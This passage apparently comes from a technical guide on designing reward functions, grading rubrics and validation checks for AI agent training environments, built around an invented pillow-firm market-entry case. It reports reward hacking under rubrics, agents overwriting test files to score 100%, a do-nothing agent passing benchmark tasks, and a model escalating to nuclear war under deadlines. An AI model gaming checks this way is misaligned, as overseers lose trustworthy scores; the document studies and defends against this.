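where wₖ is the weight of criterion *k* and sₖ is the answer's score on it. The score is often 0 or 1. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) also allows 0.5 for partly correct work, and for some criteria the AI grader only finds the relevant value in the answer and leaves the scoring to a program. That would suit a sales total or a tax rate.

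Rubrics can include faults as well as virtues. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give faults negative weights and use

reward = [Σ₊ wₖgₖ + Σ₋ |wₖ|(1 − gₖ)] / Σ |wₖ|

where gₖ is 1 if the grader finds the feature and 0 if not. The first sum covers the virtues and the second the faults, so an answer earns credit for each virtue it has and each fault it avoids. The result always lies between 0 and 1.

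A small rubric for the German decision might look like this:

| Criterion | Weight | Distributor | Buy a brand | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimates first-year sales, with a range | 3 | yes | yes | yes |
| Compares other ways of entering | 3 | no | yes | yes |
| States what would change the recommendation | 2 | no | no | yes |
| Uses invented market figures | −2 | no | yes | no |
| **Reward** | | **0.5** | **0.6** | **1.0** |

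The distributor recommendation earns 3 points for its estimate and 2 for avoiding invented figures, for a total of 5 out of 10. The recommendation to buy a brand earns 6, even though some of its evidence is invented.

Many developers would want to penalise invented figures more heavily. With a weight of −6, the distributor scores 9 out of 14, or 0.64, and buying scores 6 out of 14, or 0.43. But a blank page would also score 0.43, because it contains no invented figures. Choosing these weights is a value judgement about how much honesty matters compared with thoroughness, and someone has to justify it.

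Rubrics work well when the parts of a good answer are known and contribute more or less separately, as in many customer-support tasks. They suit strategy tasks less well, because a recommendation can estimate sales, compare alternatives and list risks, yet still rest on one bad assumption that makes the rest worthless. More detailed criteria make the grader's job clearer, but they reward an answer more for including each part than for how well the parts work together.

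Mahmoud and colleagues saw something similar when they trained a model on medical and scientific questions. Strong AI judges that used the rubric preferred the trained model's answers, while judges without the rubric preferred the original model's. Training improved completeness, but factual correctness, relevance and conciseness declined. This shows that a good grader cannot make up for what the rubric leaves out, though it doesn't prove that training made the answers worse, because judges without a rubric have their own biases.

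### Three methods, three winners

With a 70% chance of strong demand and the original rubric weights, each method picks a different winner:

| Recommendation | Average profit | Panel credit | Rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distributor | 3.2 (second) | 1 (first) | 0.5 (third) |
| Buy a brand | 4.6 (first) | 0.17 (third) | 0.6 (second) |
| Wait | 1.4 (third) | 0.5 (second) | 1.0 (first) |

This example is invented and could have been built to produce any ranking, but nothing in it is far-fetched. The risky purchase scores well on average profit because the average ignores the size of the possible loss. The panel favours the usual way of entering a country, and the most carefully argued document scores well on the rubric. The three methods measure different things, so a developer who calls each of them "strategic judgement" hides a disagreement about what that term means.

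Real tests can reverse rankings too. *Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?* reports that OpenAI's o1-preview did worse than the older GPT-4o on script concordance questions, although it had done better on other medical benchmarks. Both models are long out of date, but the result still illustrates how much a ranking can depend on the scoring method.

Adding the three rewards together wouldn't solve the problem. The developer would need to say how many million euros equal one point of panel credit, and that choice would decide the winner.

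### Comparing answers with one another

A grader may find it easier to choose the better of two recommendations than to score each one. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *ArenaRL* that separate scores become less useful as an agent improves, because its attempts become more alike and their scores bunch together, perhaps between 0.8 and 0.9. In one of their examples, regrading the same attempt changed its score about as much as scores differed between attempts. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which is small when scores bunch together, so it magnifies differences that are largely noise.

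Their alternative is to compare pairs of attempts. If every attempt meets every other, its reward is the share of comparisons that it wins:

reward = (number of wins) / (N − 1)

where N is the number of attempts. The grader sees each pair twice, in both orders, because AI judges tend to favour an answer for its position. With 16 attempts there are 120 pairs, which is expensive if each attempt is a long simulated negotiation. Zhang and colleagues therefore use a knockout tournament. They first compare every attempt with one reference attempt to decide the seeding, so that the strongest attempts don't eliminate one another early. This takes about 30 comparisons, and they report a ranking nearly as accurate as that from all 120.

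*Tournament-GRPO* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to write research reports by running several small tournaments among the same attempts and adding up the points. Its best setting scored 55.1 on a test of such reports, against 50.6 for comparing every pair and 41.2 for GRPO with separate rubric scores. But GDPO, a related method that also uses separate rubric scores, reached 50.7, so scoring attempts separately can do about as well as comparing every pair. The advantage of tournaments over both is uncertain, because the ten tournament settings ranged from 46.0 to 55.1 and averaged 51.8. The same AI model judged both the training and the final test.

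Yang and colleagues acknowledge that comparison only measures how good an attempt is relative to the others, so if all 16 recommendations are terrible, the least terrible still gets the highest reward. The average reward also doesn't measure progress, because the attempts being compared improve along with the agent.

*Tournament Style RL*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), avoids much of this by keeping the reference answers fixed. Before training, the developer collects and ranks a small set of reference answers of varying quality. Each new answer is compared with all of them, and its reward is the share of comparisons it wins. If there are five reference recommendations for Germany, from careless to excellent, an answer that beats three gets a reward of 0.6 at any stage of training. The paper reports better results than existing methods on four subjective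 tasks with two models, and people who compared the answers without knowing their source agreed.

However, once every attempt beats all five fixed references, every reward is 1 and the agent stops learning until somebody writes better ones. The references also imply a standard, as a rubric does, so if all five assume that a firm should enter Germany, a good argument for staying out may lose to them.

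Comparisons can also be circular. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Voting with the Graph*, found that AI judges preferred A to B, B to C and C to A, or produced some longer circle, in 5–9% of evaluations. They treat these circles mainly as random error and remove the preferences that cause them. That is reasonable when the judge is comparing one quality, but the German decision produces a circle without any error. Suppose the grader prefers whichever recommendation wins on at least two of profit, panel credit and the rubric. Buying beats the distributor, the distributor beats waiting, and waiting beats buying. Each wins half its contests, so all three earn 0.5 and the agent learns nothing. Removing any one of the preferences would produce a ranking, but there would be no good reason to remove that one rather than another.

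### Prohibited acts and required steps

Some conduct is wrong whichever strategy is best. The agent should not invent market research, bribe an official or sign a contract without the board's approval. Other steps are necessary in any case, such as checking that Cirrus Sleep has enough cash for the plan. The developer can express these as conditions that an attempt either meets or fails, and multiply the reward by the result:

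reward = G × S

where S is the score from one of the other methods and G is 1 if the attempt meets every condition and 0 otherwise. The recommendation to buy a brand now earns nothing, because it used invented figures. The profit ranking changes from buy, distributor, wait to distributor, wait, buy.

The score for a required behaviour should multiply the rest of the reward rather than be added to it. Yang and colleagues add a point for correct formatting to a tournament reward that runs from 0 to 1, which is fine for formatting. But if that point were for obeying the law, the best attempt could break the law and earn 1 + 0, while the worst attempt obeyed it and earned 0 + 1, so the agent would have no reason to prefer the lawful one.

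This method suits rules with few exceptions, especially when the environment's log shows whether the agent broke them. A program can check whether the agent signed a contract, but deciding whether it misled the distributor requires interpretation. If the grader wrongly decided that it had, the agent would lose the whole reward.

Rules alone also specify very little of what an agent should do. An agent can avoid every prohibited act by doing nothing, and it can meet a required step by opening the cash-flow file and ignoring it. If there are too many conditions, every attempt may fail, as with Corecraft's strict pass mark. A developer should probably keep the list of rules short and use another method to judge everything else.

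### When experts still disagree

Before choosing how to treat a disagreement, a developer should find out what kind it is. In *Experts’ responses in script concordance tests*, Lineberry, Hornos and colleagues (2019) asked ten gastroenterologists who had served on a scoring panel to answer 15 of the cases again after nine months. Their new answers agreed only modestly with their old ones (weighted kappa 0.33), although they felt confident in them. Some of the variation in a panel's answers therefore comes from inconsistency within individual experts.

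Much of the remaining disagreement came from the questions themselves. In 36% of instances, the experts said they would have collected more information before considering the proposed action, and in 20% they would not ordinarily have considered it at all. They also had different local conditions in mind. Strategists who disagree about Germany may likewise be assuming different amounts of cash or attitudes to risk. The first step is to add the missing facts to the scenario and ask the panel again.

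If a stable disagreement remains, the developer might want to preserve the spread of opinion. Panel credit preserves it only in the scoring. An agent that recommended the distributor, waiting and buying in the same proportions as the panel (60%, 30% and 10%) would score about 0.77 on average, while one that always recommended the distributor would score 1. Training would therefore remove the minority views from the agent's behaviour. To preserve them, the developer could ask the agent to estimate how the strategists would divide and reward estimates close to the real split. This would teach the agent to report the disagreement accurately, which is useful to a board, but not to make the decision.

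The grader could also reward the agent's reasoning. In the gastroenterology study, experts changed their preferred answer in 20% of instances after reading their colleagues' reasoning, so the reasons evidently carried information that the votes did not. *Examining response process validity of script concordance testing* (Wan, Tor and Hudson, 2020) compared written explanations from 209 medical students with the panel's. This can reveal a student who earned credit through faulty reasoning. For Germany, the grader could accept any of the three recommendations if the agent based it on facts in the company's files, dealt with the best objection and said what would change its mind. This is probably the best approach when several choices are defensible, but it can reward an agent for arguing well for a bad plan, so the developer needs to check the facts separately and show the arguments to experts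 who favour another option.

Dropping the item is safer when the experts cannot say why they disagree, or when each keeps changing their answer. But the developer then has to write a replacement, and may lose a test of judgement, because experts are often divided on the questions that require it. An environment that drops all such questions will be easy to score but will train an agent mainly on the routine parts of the job. In the German case, the developer could drop only the choice between the three strategies and keep the parts that can be scored.

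## Choosing who writes the scenarios and grading criteria

Someone has to write the German distributor's instructions, decide what to leave out of Cirrus Sleep's accounts, and define what a good recommendation must contain. The obvious choice is a strategist who has taken companies into Germany. Other candidates are people who teach strategy or design exercises, the engineers who build the environment, AI models, and the people affected by the advice.

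### What practising experts leave out

The best argument for having practitioners write the scenarios and grading criteria is that they know how the work really gets done. *Protocols for Cognitive Task Analysis* (Hoffman, 2005) describes a weather forecaster who predicted when fog would lift by looking towards the city centre and counting the floors she could see. If the tenth floor was still hidden at 10 a.m., no pilot would take off until after lunch. The rule was useful, but nobody would put it in an official procedure, so a scenario writer who worked only from manuals would never find it.

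Practitioners often can't list such rules when asked, because years of practice have made them automatic. In *The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014), researchers filmed three experts teaching a cricothyrotomy, an emergency operation that opens the airway through the front of the neck. They compared each lesson with a list of 46 steps they had compiled from detailed interviews with surgeons.

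| Kind of step | Steps on the list | Average number left out |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical knowledge | 14 | 10 (71%) |
| Actions | 27 | 14 (51%) |
| Decisions | 5 | 3.6 (73%) |

The experts were teaching at the time, so they had good reason to be complete. Even when they mentioned an action, they usually didn't explain how to do it. The study covered only three experts and one operation, but *An Opportunity for Cognitive Task Analysis in Neonatal Resuscitation*, a review, also puts the share of important decisions that medical experts leave out at about 70%. Strategists may well omit more, since much less of their work is visible.

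If a rubric leaves out a check that every strategist makes without thinking, an agent loses no points for skipping it, so training gives the agent no incentive to learn it.

### Interviews about real cases

Cognitive task analysis is a family of methods for uncovering this unspoken knowledge. In one of them, the critical decision method, the interviewer asks about a real case instead of general principles. Klein and MacGregor (1988), in *Knowledge Elicitation of Recognition-Primed Decision Making*, describe roughly these steps:

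1. The interviewer asks for a difficult case, preferably from the last three months, in which someone less experienced might have failed. Cases in which the expert made a mistake are useful too.
2. The expert tells the whole story, with as few interruptions as possible.
3. Together they draw up a timeline of what happened and what the expert knew at each point.
4. The interviewer goes back through the timeline and asks what the expert noticed whenever their view of the situation changed.
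5. At each decision, the interviewer asks what else the expert or a novice could have done, and why the expert didn't do it. Other questions cover missing information, similar past cases and what would have happened if the expert had not acted.

The questions about rejected options are especially useful to a scenario writer. Klein and MacGregor describe a commander who had to rescue an unconscious woman from an overpass. He considered the usual harness and a second standard piece of equipment, rejected both, and used a ladder belt. If he had only been asked to describe the rescue, he might have mentioned only the belt. But the environment has to reflect why the harness was wrong, or the agent will learn to use a ladder belt in every rescue.

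A strategist might say that she chose a German distributor for his contacts. If asked about the timeline, she might explain that she had already turned down a bigger firm. That firm had accepted every term at the first meeting, which she took as a sign that it didn't plan to order much. The developer could then write a simulated distributor who agrees too easily, and a grading criterion that rewards asking for a minimum order.

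In the cricothyrotomy study, this kind of questioning raised the number of steps that experts described from 20 to 31 out of 46, but each expert still left out about a third. The list of 46 steps came from interviews, so it omits any step that all the surgeons forgot.

Interviewing more people helps, though researchers differ on how many are enough. *Insights on Public Health Professionals Non-technical Skills in an Emergency Response* used the critical decision method with 10 people who had worked on outbreaks such as Ebola, and notes that interviews usually stop adding new information after the first five or six. The *Joint EAES-SAGES framework for developing procedure-specific surgical quality assessment tools* suggests that more than 15 is typical, and allows three to six months for the work.

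The mix of people probably matters more than the number. *Stepwise development of a simulation environment for operating room teams* broke down an operation that injects cement into a damaged vertebra. Surgeons and nurses shared 18 sub-steps, but anaesthetists had 22 of their own and shared only five with either profession. Interviews with fifteen surgeons would have missed most of the anaesthetist's job. For Germany, the developer should also talk to a finance director and someone who has been a distributor.

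The method is weaker for strategy, where results can take years to appear. Klein and his colleagues developed it with fire commanders, who see the results of a decision within minutes and can describe the decision soon afterwards. A strategist explaining why she rejected a German brand three years ago already knows that the brand later collapsed, and may remember doubts she never had. The interviewer should therefore compare her story with the emails and memos she wrote at the time.

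Some developers start from finished work instead of relying on memory. *FinProBench* (2026), a test for financial agents, extracts criteria from documents professionals produced, combines them into a standard for each role, then adapts that standard to each task. Its designers estimate that this cuts the time per task from about four hours to 35 minutes. However, a finished report seldom shows which options its author rejected or how the author knew a figure was wrong.

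Experts can also reveal their standards by correcting an agent. In *Efficient Test-Time Adaptation through Human-Agent Interaction*, Wang, Gandhi and colleagues (2026) had 30 people work with an agent on 600 writing and visual design tasks. An AI model drafted criteria for each task and revised them based on the person's edits and comments, and the person could correct its misunderstandings. The resulting rubrics caught 16.0–22.3% more failures than rubrics written by models or people alone. However, they mixed professional standards with personal taste, so other experts might not consider all of these to be failures. A developer would have to ask other experts which criteria they share.

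### Exercise designers and the Delphi method

Instructors and exercise designers have watched many learners go wrong, so they know which mistakes are common and how to build a scenario that brings them out. Their main weakness is that they tend to teach the official way of doing the job. The US Army, for example, based its simulated soldiers' behaviour on written doctrine and on experts from its training schools. The National Research Council's *Modeling Human and Organizational Behavior* (1998) recommends doctrine as a starting point because the organisation has written it down and agreed to it. But real forces depart from doctrine, sometimes for good reasons such as surprising an enemy, so the council also wanted developers to watch real units on exercises.

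Once several experts have suggested criteria, the developer has to choose among them. A meeting is a poor way to do this, partly because, as Klein and MacGregor note, experts may be unwilling to contradict one another for professional reasons. In the Delphi method, each expert answers alone. A coordinator merges the suggestions into a list and asks the panel to rate each item. The coordinator then shows the panel the spread of ratings, usually with anonymous comments, and asks for new ratings. The rounds continue until the ratings settle or the panel reaches an agreed limit.

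Suppose eight strategists rate the criterion "compares other ways of entering" from 1 (irrelevant) to 7 (essential), and the developer counts a standard deviation of 1 or less as consensus. In one round they answer 7, 7, 6, 6, 5, 4, 3 and 2, a standard deviation of about 1.7. In the next they answer 7, 6, 6, 6, 5, 5, 5 and 4, which lowers it to about 0.9. The panel now agrees that the criterion is fairly important. The sceptics may have read a good argument or given in to the majority, and the ratings don't show which. The coordinator should ask everyone who changes a rating to explain why.

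*Expert-derived recommendations for designing and facilitating tabletop crisis exercises* (Wallace, Bollfrass and colleagues, 2025) used three Delphi rounds to find out what makes a good discussion-based crisis exercise. A panel of 16 researchers and professionals identified 40 features in the first round and reached consensus on 29 of them by the third. The panel agreed that clear objectives, good facilitation and a good debriefing were critical, but that fidelity, meaning how closely the exercise resembles a real crisis, was not essential.

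Realism still matters when training an AI agent. People in a crisis exercise know what a real ministry or hospital is like, so they can ignore an unrealistic detail, and the debriefing corrects false lessons. An agent trained by reward gets no debriefing, and it will learn from the unrealistic detail if doing so raises its reward. Wallace and colleagues also collected opinions about exercises rather than measuring what people learned from them. They chose the Delphi method partly because experiments on exercise design are difficult.

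Interviews and Delphi panels work well together. *Using the Delphi technique and critical decisions method* (2026) describes how researchers planned training for nursing students in recognising sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They drew realistic scenarios from interviews about critical decisions, and a Delphi panel of sepsis leaders decided what the curriculum should contain. This division of labour seems sensible because a panel is good at choosing from a list but may not notice what is missing from it.

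### Engineers and the people affected

Environment engineers know what software can reset, record and check, and many have seen agents find loopholes that no strategist would think of. They also know that a criterion such as "shows a good feel for the market" is of little use to a grader. But their drafts tend to leave out whatever is hard to program. For example, a distributor's stock is easy to simulate, but his gradual loss of trust in Cirrus Sleep is much harder. The National Research Council recommended mixed teams of psychologists, computer scientists and specialists in the work being simulated, with sociologists and organisational scientists added for simulations of larger groups. This is better than having engineers work from an expert's notes, because they may not notice what is missing.

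The people affected by the work know things that the professionals don't. A patient knows whether she understood the doctor's explanation, and Cirrus Sleep's warehouse manager knows whether anyone could have carried out the German plan. Hoffman recommends interviewing clients for this reason. A new tool might please weather forecasters but do nothing for the pilots who use their forecasts. He suggests asking clients, for example, when they distrusted what they received and what they needed but never got.

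Clients are less able than experts to judge whether advice is technically sound, and may prefer a confident consultant to a correct one. *Trace2Eval* (2026), a test of coding agents, therefore combines both groups. Its designers analysed the reasons people gave for their preferences, and experts used these to define 11 aspects of quality. The experts also set the weights, giving 50% to accuracy, 35% to code quality and 15% to user experience. They based these weights on what they thought mattered to users, although they could have asked the users directly.

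For some work, the people affected should do more than supply concerns for experts to weigh. If the agent's advice could close a factory, strategists have no special authority to judge whether a higher profit justifies losing 200 jobs, because that isn't a technical question. The developer should ask employees and owners separately and record any disagreement.

### What AI models can write

AI models can draft scenarios for a hundred countries and industries in far less time than a panel of strategists would need. This variety matters because an agent trained on only a few cases may learn to handle only those. The models' training data also covers more industries than any one strategist has worked in.

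Most developers still have people review what the models write. For *PPT-Eval* (2026), a test of agents that edit presentations, models drafted the rubrics and six human experts revised them, then swapped them to check one another's work. This took about 150 hours. For *KWBench* (2026), a test of whether agents notice problems that nobody has pointed out, at least three different models drafted criteria and an author chose the best from each.

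Expert review can change a draft a great deal, whoever wrote it. For *OfficeTown* (2026), a simulated workplace, 71 experts made 3,842 recommendations to edit, remove, merge or split criteria. The final version had 406 tasks and included some changes that the designers made after the review without asking the experts again.

The main defect of model-written criteria is that they are often incomplete or vague. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an answer that correctly names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia, which gets full marks under a model-written rubric that checks only the capital. In the German case, the criterion "estimates first-year sales, with a range" would give full marks to an estimate of between zero and ten million pillows.

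Their method, RubricArmor, looks for such loopholes before training begins. One AI model writes a bad answer that should satisfy every criterion. A grader checks that the answer gets full marks, and a separate judge confirms that it has a serious defect. Another model must then rewrite the rubric to lower the bad answer's score without damaging the criteria that already worked. The process repeats for up to seven rounds, or stops earlier if the rubric no longer changes.

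Yang and colleagues tested the rubrics on pairs of answers in which one was already known to be better. Rubrics that a model wrote directly gave the better answer a higher score 70.1% of the time, with half credit for ties. RubricArmor raised this to 77.1%, while the best existing method reached 74.0%. Asking the model to criticise its own rubric without writing a bad answer reached only 71.7%. In one test, RubricArmor increased the average number of criteria only from 4.4 to 4.7, so the improvement didn't come from making rubrics much longer.

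They then trained three small models with the repaired rubrics. RubricArmor gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons, including all those that corrected for length or style. This suggests the repairs close some loopholes that models would otherwise exploit during training, though another AI model judged the results.

Using a better model to draft rubrics can improve them more than repairing them afterward. On one set of questions, repairs raised the accuracy of rubrics written by Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small, cheap model, from 62.1% to 73.6%. GLM-5.1's rubrics scored 85.4% before any repairs, which then added less than a point. So a developer should probably try a stronger model before building an elaborate repair process.

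RubricArmor also can't supply knowledge that all its models lack. In the main experiments, the same model wrote the rubric, attacked it, confirmed the defects and made the repairs. If that model hasn't learned that an eager distributor is a bad sign, it won't write an answer that exploits the rubric's failure to mention this, and the judge won't detect the problem in such an answer. The tests covered general conversation, reasoning, mathematics, coding and safety, where models have extensive knowledge. For strategy, it would make sense to keep the automated attacks but have an experienced strategist write some of the bad answers and confirm the defects.

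### Keeping the jobs separate

An environment needs someone to write the scenarios, someone to write the grading criteria, a grader to apply the criteria, and a validator to check the environment as a whole. There are good reasons to give these jobs to different people or models.

A strategist who plants a clue in Cirrus Sleep's accounts already has an answer in mind. If she also writes the criteria, they will tend to reward finding her clue, even if the file reasonably supports another conclusion. The developer can ask a second strategist to draft criteria after reading only what the agent will see. If he misses the clue, it may be too well hidden, or less important than she thinks. *KWBench*, by contrast, gives its criteria-writing models the correct answer, the key insight and a list of common errors. That suits a test of whether an agent notices one particular problem, but in a case with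 several defensible answers, it would reward agents for agreeing with the scenario writer.

People who write a criterion know what they meant by it, so they can apply it consistently even if the wording is vague. Having someone else apply it tests whether the wording conveys that meaning. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company Forum AI separates these jobs when it builds AI graders. Senior experts help develop the standards, and a largely different group applies them to examples. If that group keeps disagreeing about a standard, the company rewrites it. On new examples of AI news reporting, experts using the finished neutrality standard reached 0.72 on Krippendorff's alpha, an agreement statistic with the same zero and maximum as weighted kappa.

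Forum AI also finalizes the standards before it adjusts the AI grader, so nobody can improve the grader's results by changing what the standards mean. Developers who use AI models both to write the rubric and to grade should at least use a different model for each, since a model that makes a mistake about the task when writing the rubric will probably repeat it when grading.

The validator should have no part in building the environment. The National Research Council advised this for military simulations. It also recommended documentation that lets an outsider judge whether the assumptions suit the intended use. In *Thumb on the scale*, Epstein (2026) proposes that someone who did not write the rubric should audit an AI judge's decisions. He borrows the idea from wargaming, where some specialists regard the referee as the most powerful player because the referee decides what every move achieves.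 He has not yet tested whether such audits help.

In *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (2026), one consultant with more than 15 years of experience reviewed both the scenarios (the tasks and their hidden traps) and the grading criteria (the rubric and automatic checks). This probably made the test more coherent, but if that consultant had a mistaken idea of good consulting, the process would not have exposed it.

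Assigning each role to a different person costs more, and a small team may not be able to do it. If the team can afford only one outsider, that person should be the validator. An outside validator can notice planted answers, vague criteria, and assumptions that everyone on the team shares, especially if the validator comes from a different professional background.

### Who gains if the environment passes

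A vendor paid per environment earns more by building many of them quickly. It pays for every hour an expert spends finding faults, and it loses a sale whenever the expert rejects a scenario. When an AI laboratory checks its own environments, its staff may be slow to question one in which the scores keep rising, because they want to see the agent improve.

Goldfarb and colleagues compare AI companies that evaluate their own products to firms that audit their own accounts. Forum AI, which offers independent evaluation, gains if laboratories accept this argument, but the argument is still reasonable. However, outside evaluators may not know how the agent was trained or which loopholes it has already found, so the laboratory's engineers still have to explain the system and answer questions.

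Experts can have a conflict of interest without being paid for a particular result. A consultant who has spent 20 years recommending distributors has a reputation to protect, and may sincerely regard a firm that buys a German brand as reckless. Goldfarb and colleagues say that Forum AI chooses panels with varied professional and intellectual backgrounds. When its experts still disagree, a larger group decides, by majority vote if necessary. This produces a usable label, but the result can still depend on who is on the panel. The developer of the German scenario should include a founder who entered the market without consultants and an adviser who has advised clients against expanding abroad, and record how each voted.

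The customer's influence is harder to settle. The crisis-exercise experts in the study by Wallace and colleagues could not agree on how much say a sponsor should have. For a training environment, a workable rule is that the laboratory decides the agent's purpose and the experts decide what counts as good performance. The validator's fee should be the same whether the environment passes or fails, and the vendor should receive part of its payment only after the validator has finished.

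## Testing the simulated people and events

A validator can find many faults in an environment without knowing anything about strategy. The easiest way is to run simple agents whose results should be easy to predict. If an agent that does nothing earns a good score, something is wrong with the tasks or the reward, and it is too early to pay experts to judge the finer details.

### Checks that need no expert

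*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) audited ten widely used tests of AI agents. One was τ-bench, in which an agent serves customers of a fictional airline and a fictional online shop. The do-nothing agent mentioned earlier, which passed 38% of the airline tasks, comes from this audit. It returned only empty responses, yet it did better than an agent based on GPT-4o. In the tasks it passed, the customer asks for something the airline's rules forbid, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and the test counted an attempt as a success if the booking records were unchanged at the end. An agent that never read the rules therefore got the same credit as one that read them and refused. Only 6% of the shop's tasks had this fault.

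*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) later ran 14 models on the airline tasks. Claude Opus 4.1 passed 54%, but GPT-5 passed 30% and at least six others passed fewer, so at least seven models scored below an agent that did nothing. Training on such tasks would be harmful because a weak agent could raise its reward by learning to ignore customers.

Seven of the ten tests had faults in their tasks, and seven had faults in the way they checked results. In one coding test, agents could overwrite the files that checked their work and score 100% without solving anything.

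An agent that acts at random is another useful check. If it makes money in Germany, the simulated market is too easy to profit in. A third simple agent always gives the same advice without opening a file. Siddiqui and Perera (2026) used a similar check in *RehearsalBench* for simulated bank call centres, where AI models choose changes to staffing and automation. They accepted a bank only if the best plan they could find beat both making no change and a generic plan chosen without the bank's data.

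At two of the 14 banks, no available plan reliably beat making no change, but none of the ten models explicitly recommended making no change. One model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, submitted plans that changed nothing in 75% of its runs, mostly at banks where a change would have helped. An environment for market entry likewise needs both cases where the firm should enter and cases where it should stay out. Otherwise, the agent can earn its reward by making the same choice every time.

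A known good solution should score well. Churiwal, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *KiranaBench*, simulated an Indian general store and tried it with scripted shopkeepers before any AI model. A sensible shopkeeper earned 103,434 rupees in 30 days, while a shop that nobody managed lost 114,995. Two of the four AI models they then tested lost even more than the unmanaged shop, because they kept paying for goods they couldn't sell. The scripted results make this easier to interpret, since they show that a competent manager can make a profit there. (The scripted shopkeeper had advantages, such as seeing the stock directly, so the size of the gap means less.)

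When a known good solution fails, the environment is probably broken. Zhu and colleagues found that changes to real websites had broken 13 of the 46 browser tasks in one test, which lowered a leading agent's score by 28 percentage points. The German decision as a whole has no known good solution, but some parts of it do. For example, if the developer sets the lowest price that the distributor will accept and the highest that Cirrus Sleep can pay, a scripted negotiator that offers a price in between should get a deal.

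The next step is to test the simulation with extreme inputs. If the agent prices a pillow at €1 million, sales should fall to zero, and if it orders ten million pillows, the warehouse should run out of room. The inputs have to be extreme in ways that could expose errors. One test of code for graphics chips used many different numbers but always the same data shape, so it overstated the share of correct programs by about 31 percentage points.

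The validator should also read logs of successful attempts. In *UserProxyBench*, nearly a quarter of successful runs contained a violation by the simulated user, and the most common kind hardly showed up in the agent's reward. If the simulated distributor reveals his lowest price, for example, the agent may get an excellent deal without negotiating.

### Small changes to the assumptions

Sensitivity analysis means changing an assumption and checking whether the conclusion changes. In the earlier profit example, the three recommendations earn these averages (in millions of euros) if the chance of strong demand is *p*:

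distributor = 6p − 1

buy a brand = 18p − 8

wait = 2p

Waiting is best when *p* is below 25%, the distributor is best between 25% and 58%, and buying is best above that. If experts' estimates of *p* range from 30% to 50%, the distributor is best whoever is right, so the developer doesn't need to settle their disagreement. If the estimates range from 50% to 70%, the choice between the distributor and buying depends on which estimate is right.

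Changing one assumption at a time can miss combinations that change which option is better. At a 50% chance of strong demand, the distributor option has expected earnings of €2.0 million and buying has €1.0 million. The distributor option stays ahead if the chance rises to 55%, or if the possible loss from buying falls from €8 million to €7 million. With both changes, buying is ahead, at €2.35 million to €2.30 million.

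The ranges should come from evidence where there is any. Based on a customer survey, Siddiqui and Perera assumed that an AI voice agent could handle 14–36% of calls, and they used wide ranges for quantities that nobody had measured. They then ran every plan under the assumptions described to the model, and under both less and more favourable ones.

Details of the scenario need to be varied in testing, just as numbers do. In the nuclear crises simulated for *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), GPT-5.2 won none of its open-ended games but 75% of its games with a deadline, twice by escalating to strategic nuclear war. Someone who had tested only the open-ended version would have thought the model was restrained. A deadline such as a board meeting on Friday might change an agent's behaviour towards a distributor just as much.

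### Replaying a real case

Running simple agents and changing assumptions can expose an absurd simulation, but a simulation can pass both checks and still be wrong about the world. Historical replay tests the simulation against a past case. The developer sets up the case as it stood at the start, enters the decisions people actually made, and compares the results with the record.

Siddiqui and Perera estimated customers' behaviour from a bank's call records for January to June 1999. They then gave the simulator the call times for July to December and the number of staff on duty, and checked whether simulated callers waited and hung up as often as real ones. They set the criteria beforehand and repeated the test with a second bank. The simulator reproduced the overall figures both times.

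But these records describe ordinary calls, so they can't validate the simulated effects of an AI voice agent. Siddiqui and Perera report that models from every developer overestimated the number of repeat calls a voice agent would cause by a factor of about five. This error is measured against the simulator's figure, which rests on an assumption, so the models' estimates may be closer to the truth.

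One problem with replaying past cases is that an AI model may remember how they ended. *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It* (Li, Wang and Ma, 2026) tested a method that weakens the influence of remembered outcomes when models trade shares using past data. With this method, the most affected model's average return fell by 67.1%. For the three larger models, returns hardly changed in 2025, a period the models had not trained on, which suggests that the method mainly reduced the influence of memory without reducing skill.

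Evidence is mixed on how much it helps to disguise a real case so that a model can't rely on memory. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) asked a model to choose between rival explanations in five scientific episodes. The model was right 87% of the time with the real names and 48% without them, close to the 50% expected from guessing. However, removing the names also cut accuracy from 83% to 25% on two invented episodes, which the model could not have remembered, so the names must have given other clues too. In *SocietyBench* (2026), which replays events such as the US ruling on TikTok, restoring the real names and dates improved calibration by only 1 point on average.

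Disguising a case can also fail, because the model may still recognise it. Siddiqui and Perera cite research in which GPT-4o worked out the company, quarter and year of an anonymised call with investors. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) describes a simple memory test in which the model is given only a company's name and a date, then asked which way the outcome went. A model that answers confidently probably remembers the outcome. Cases that ended after the model's training cutoff, or that come from a company's private files, are safer.

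A model's prior knowledge can also look like learning. In *Frontier Autolab* (2026), a simulated firm worked through fifty years of technological history, and its scores rose over time. The firm might have been learning from its earlier decisions, or the model might have known more about recent technology. The researchers concluded that simulating past eras cannot show which explanation is correct.

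The other problem is that history records only one version of events. *From Script to Stage* (2025) describes a simulation of the Cuban missile crisis in which Kennedy always took a hard line, and the crisis ended in limited conflict instead of peacefully. That outcome may be right, but there is no record to check it against. The same problem arises whenever an agent does something the real company didn't do, which will happen constantly in training.

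Comparing a simulation with several real companies helps a little. Some firms have entered Germany through distributors and others by buying brands, so developers could check whether the simulation reproduces both sets of results. But the reasons firms chose one route over the other may also have affected their results. If the buyers had more cash, a simulation that attributes their success to buying brands would match the results but still produce bad advice for a firm with less cash.

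### People in place of simulated customers

Simulated people are much easier to test than simulated markets, because researchers can put real people in the same position. Zhou, Sun and colleagues did this in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, which compared 31 simulated customers with 451 real people on 165 airline and retail tasks from τ-bench. Each person read an instruction, such as to book a one-way flight from New York to Seattle, talked to the agent as that customer, and rated the conversation. Three separate groups each covered all the tasks, and the agent was always GPT-5.2.

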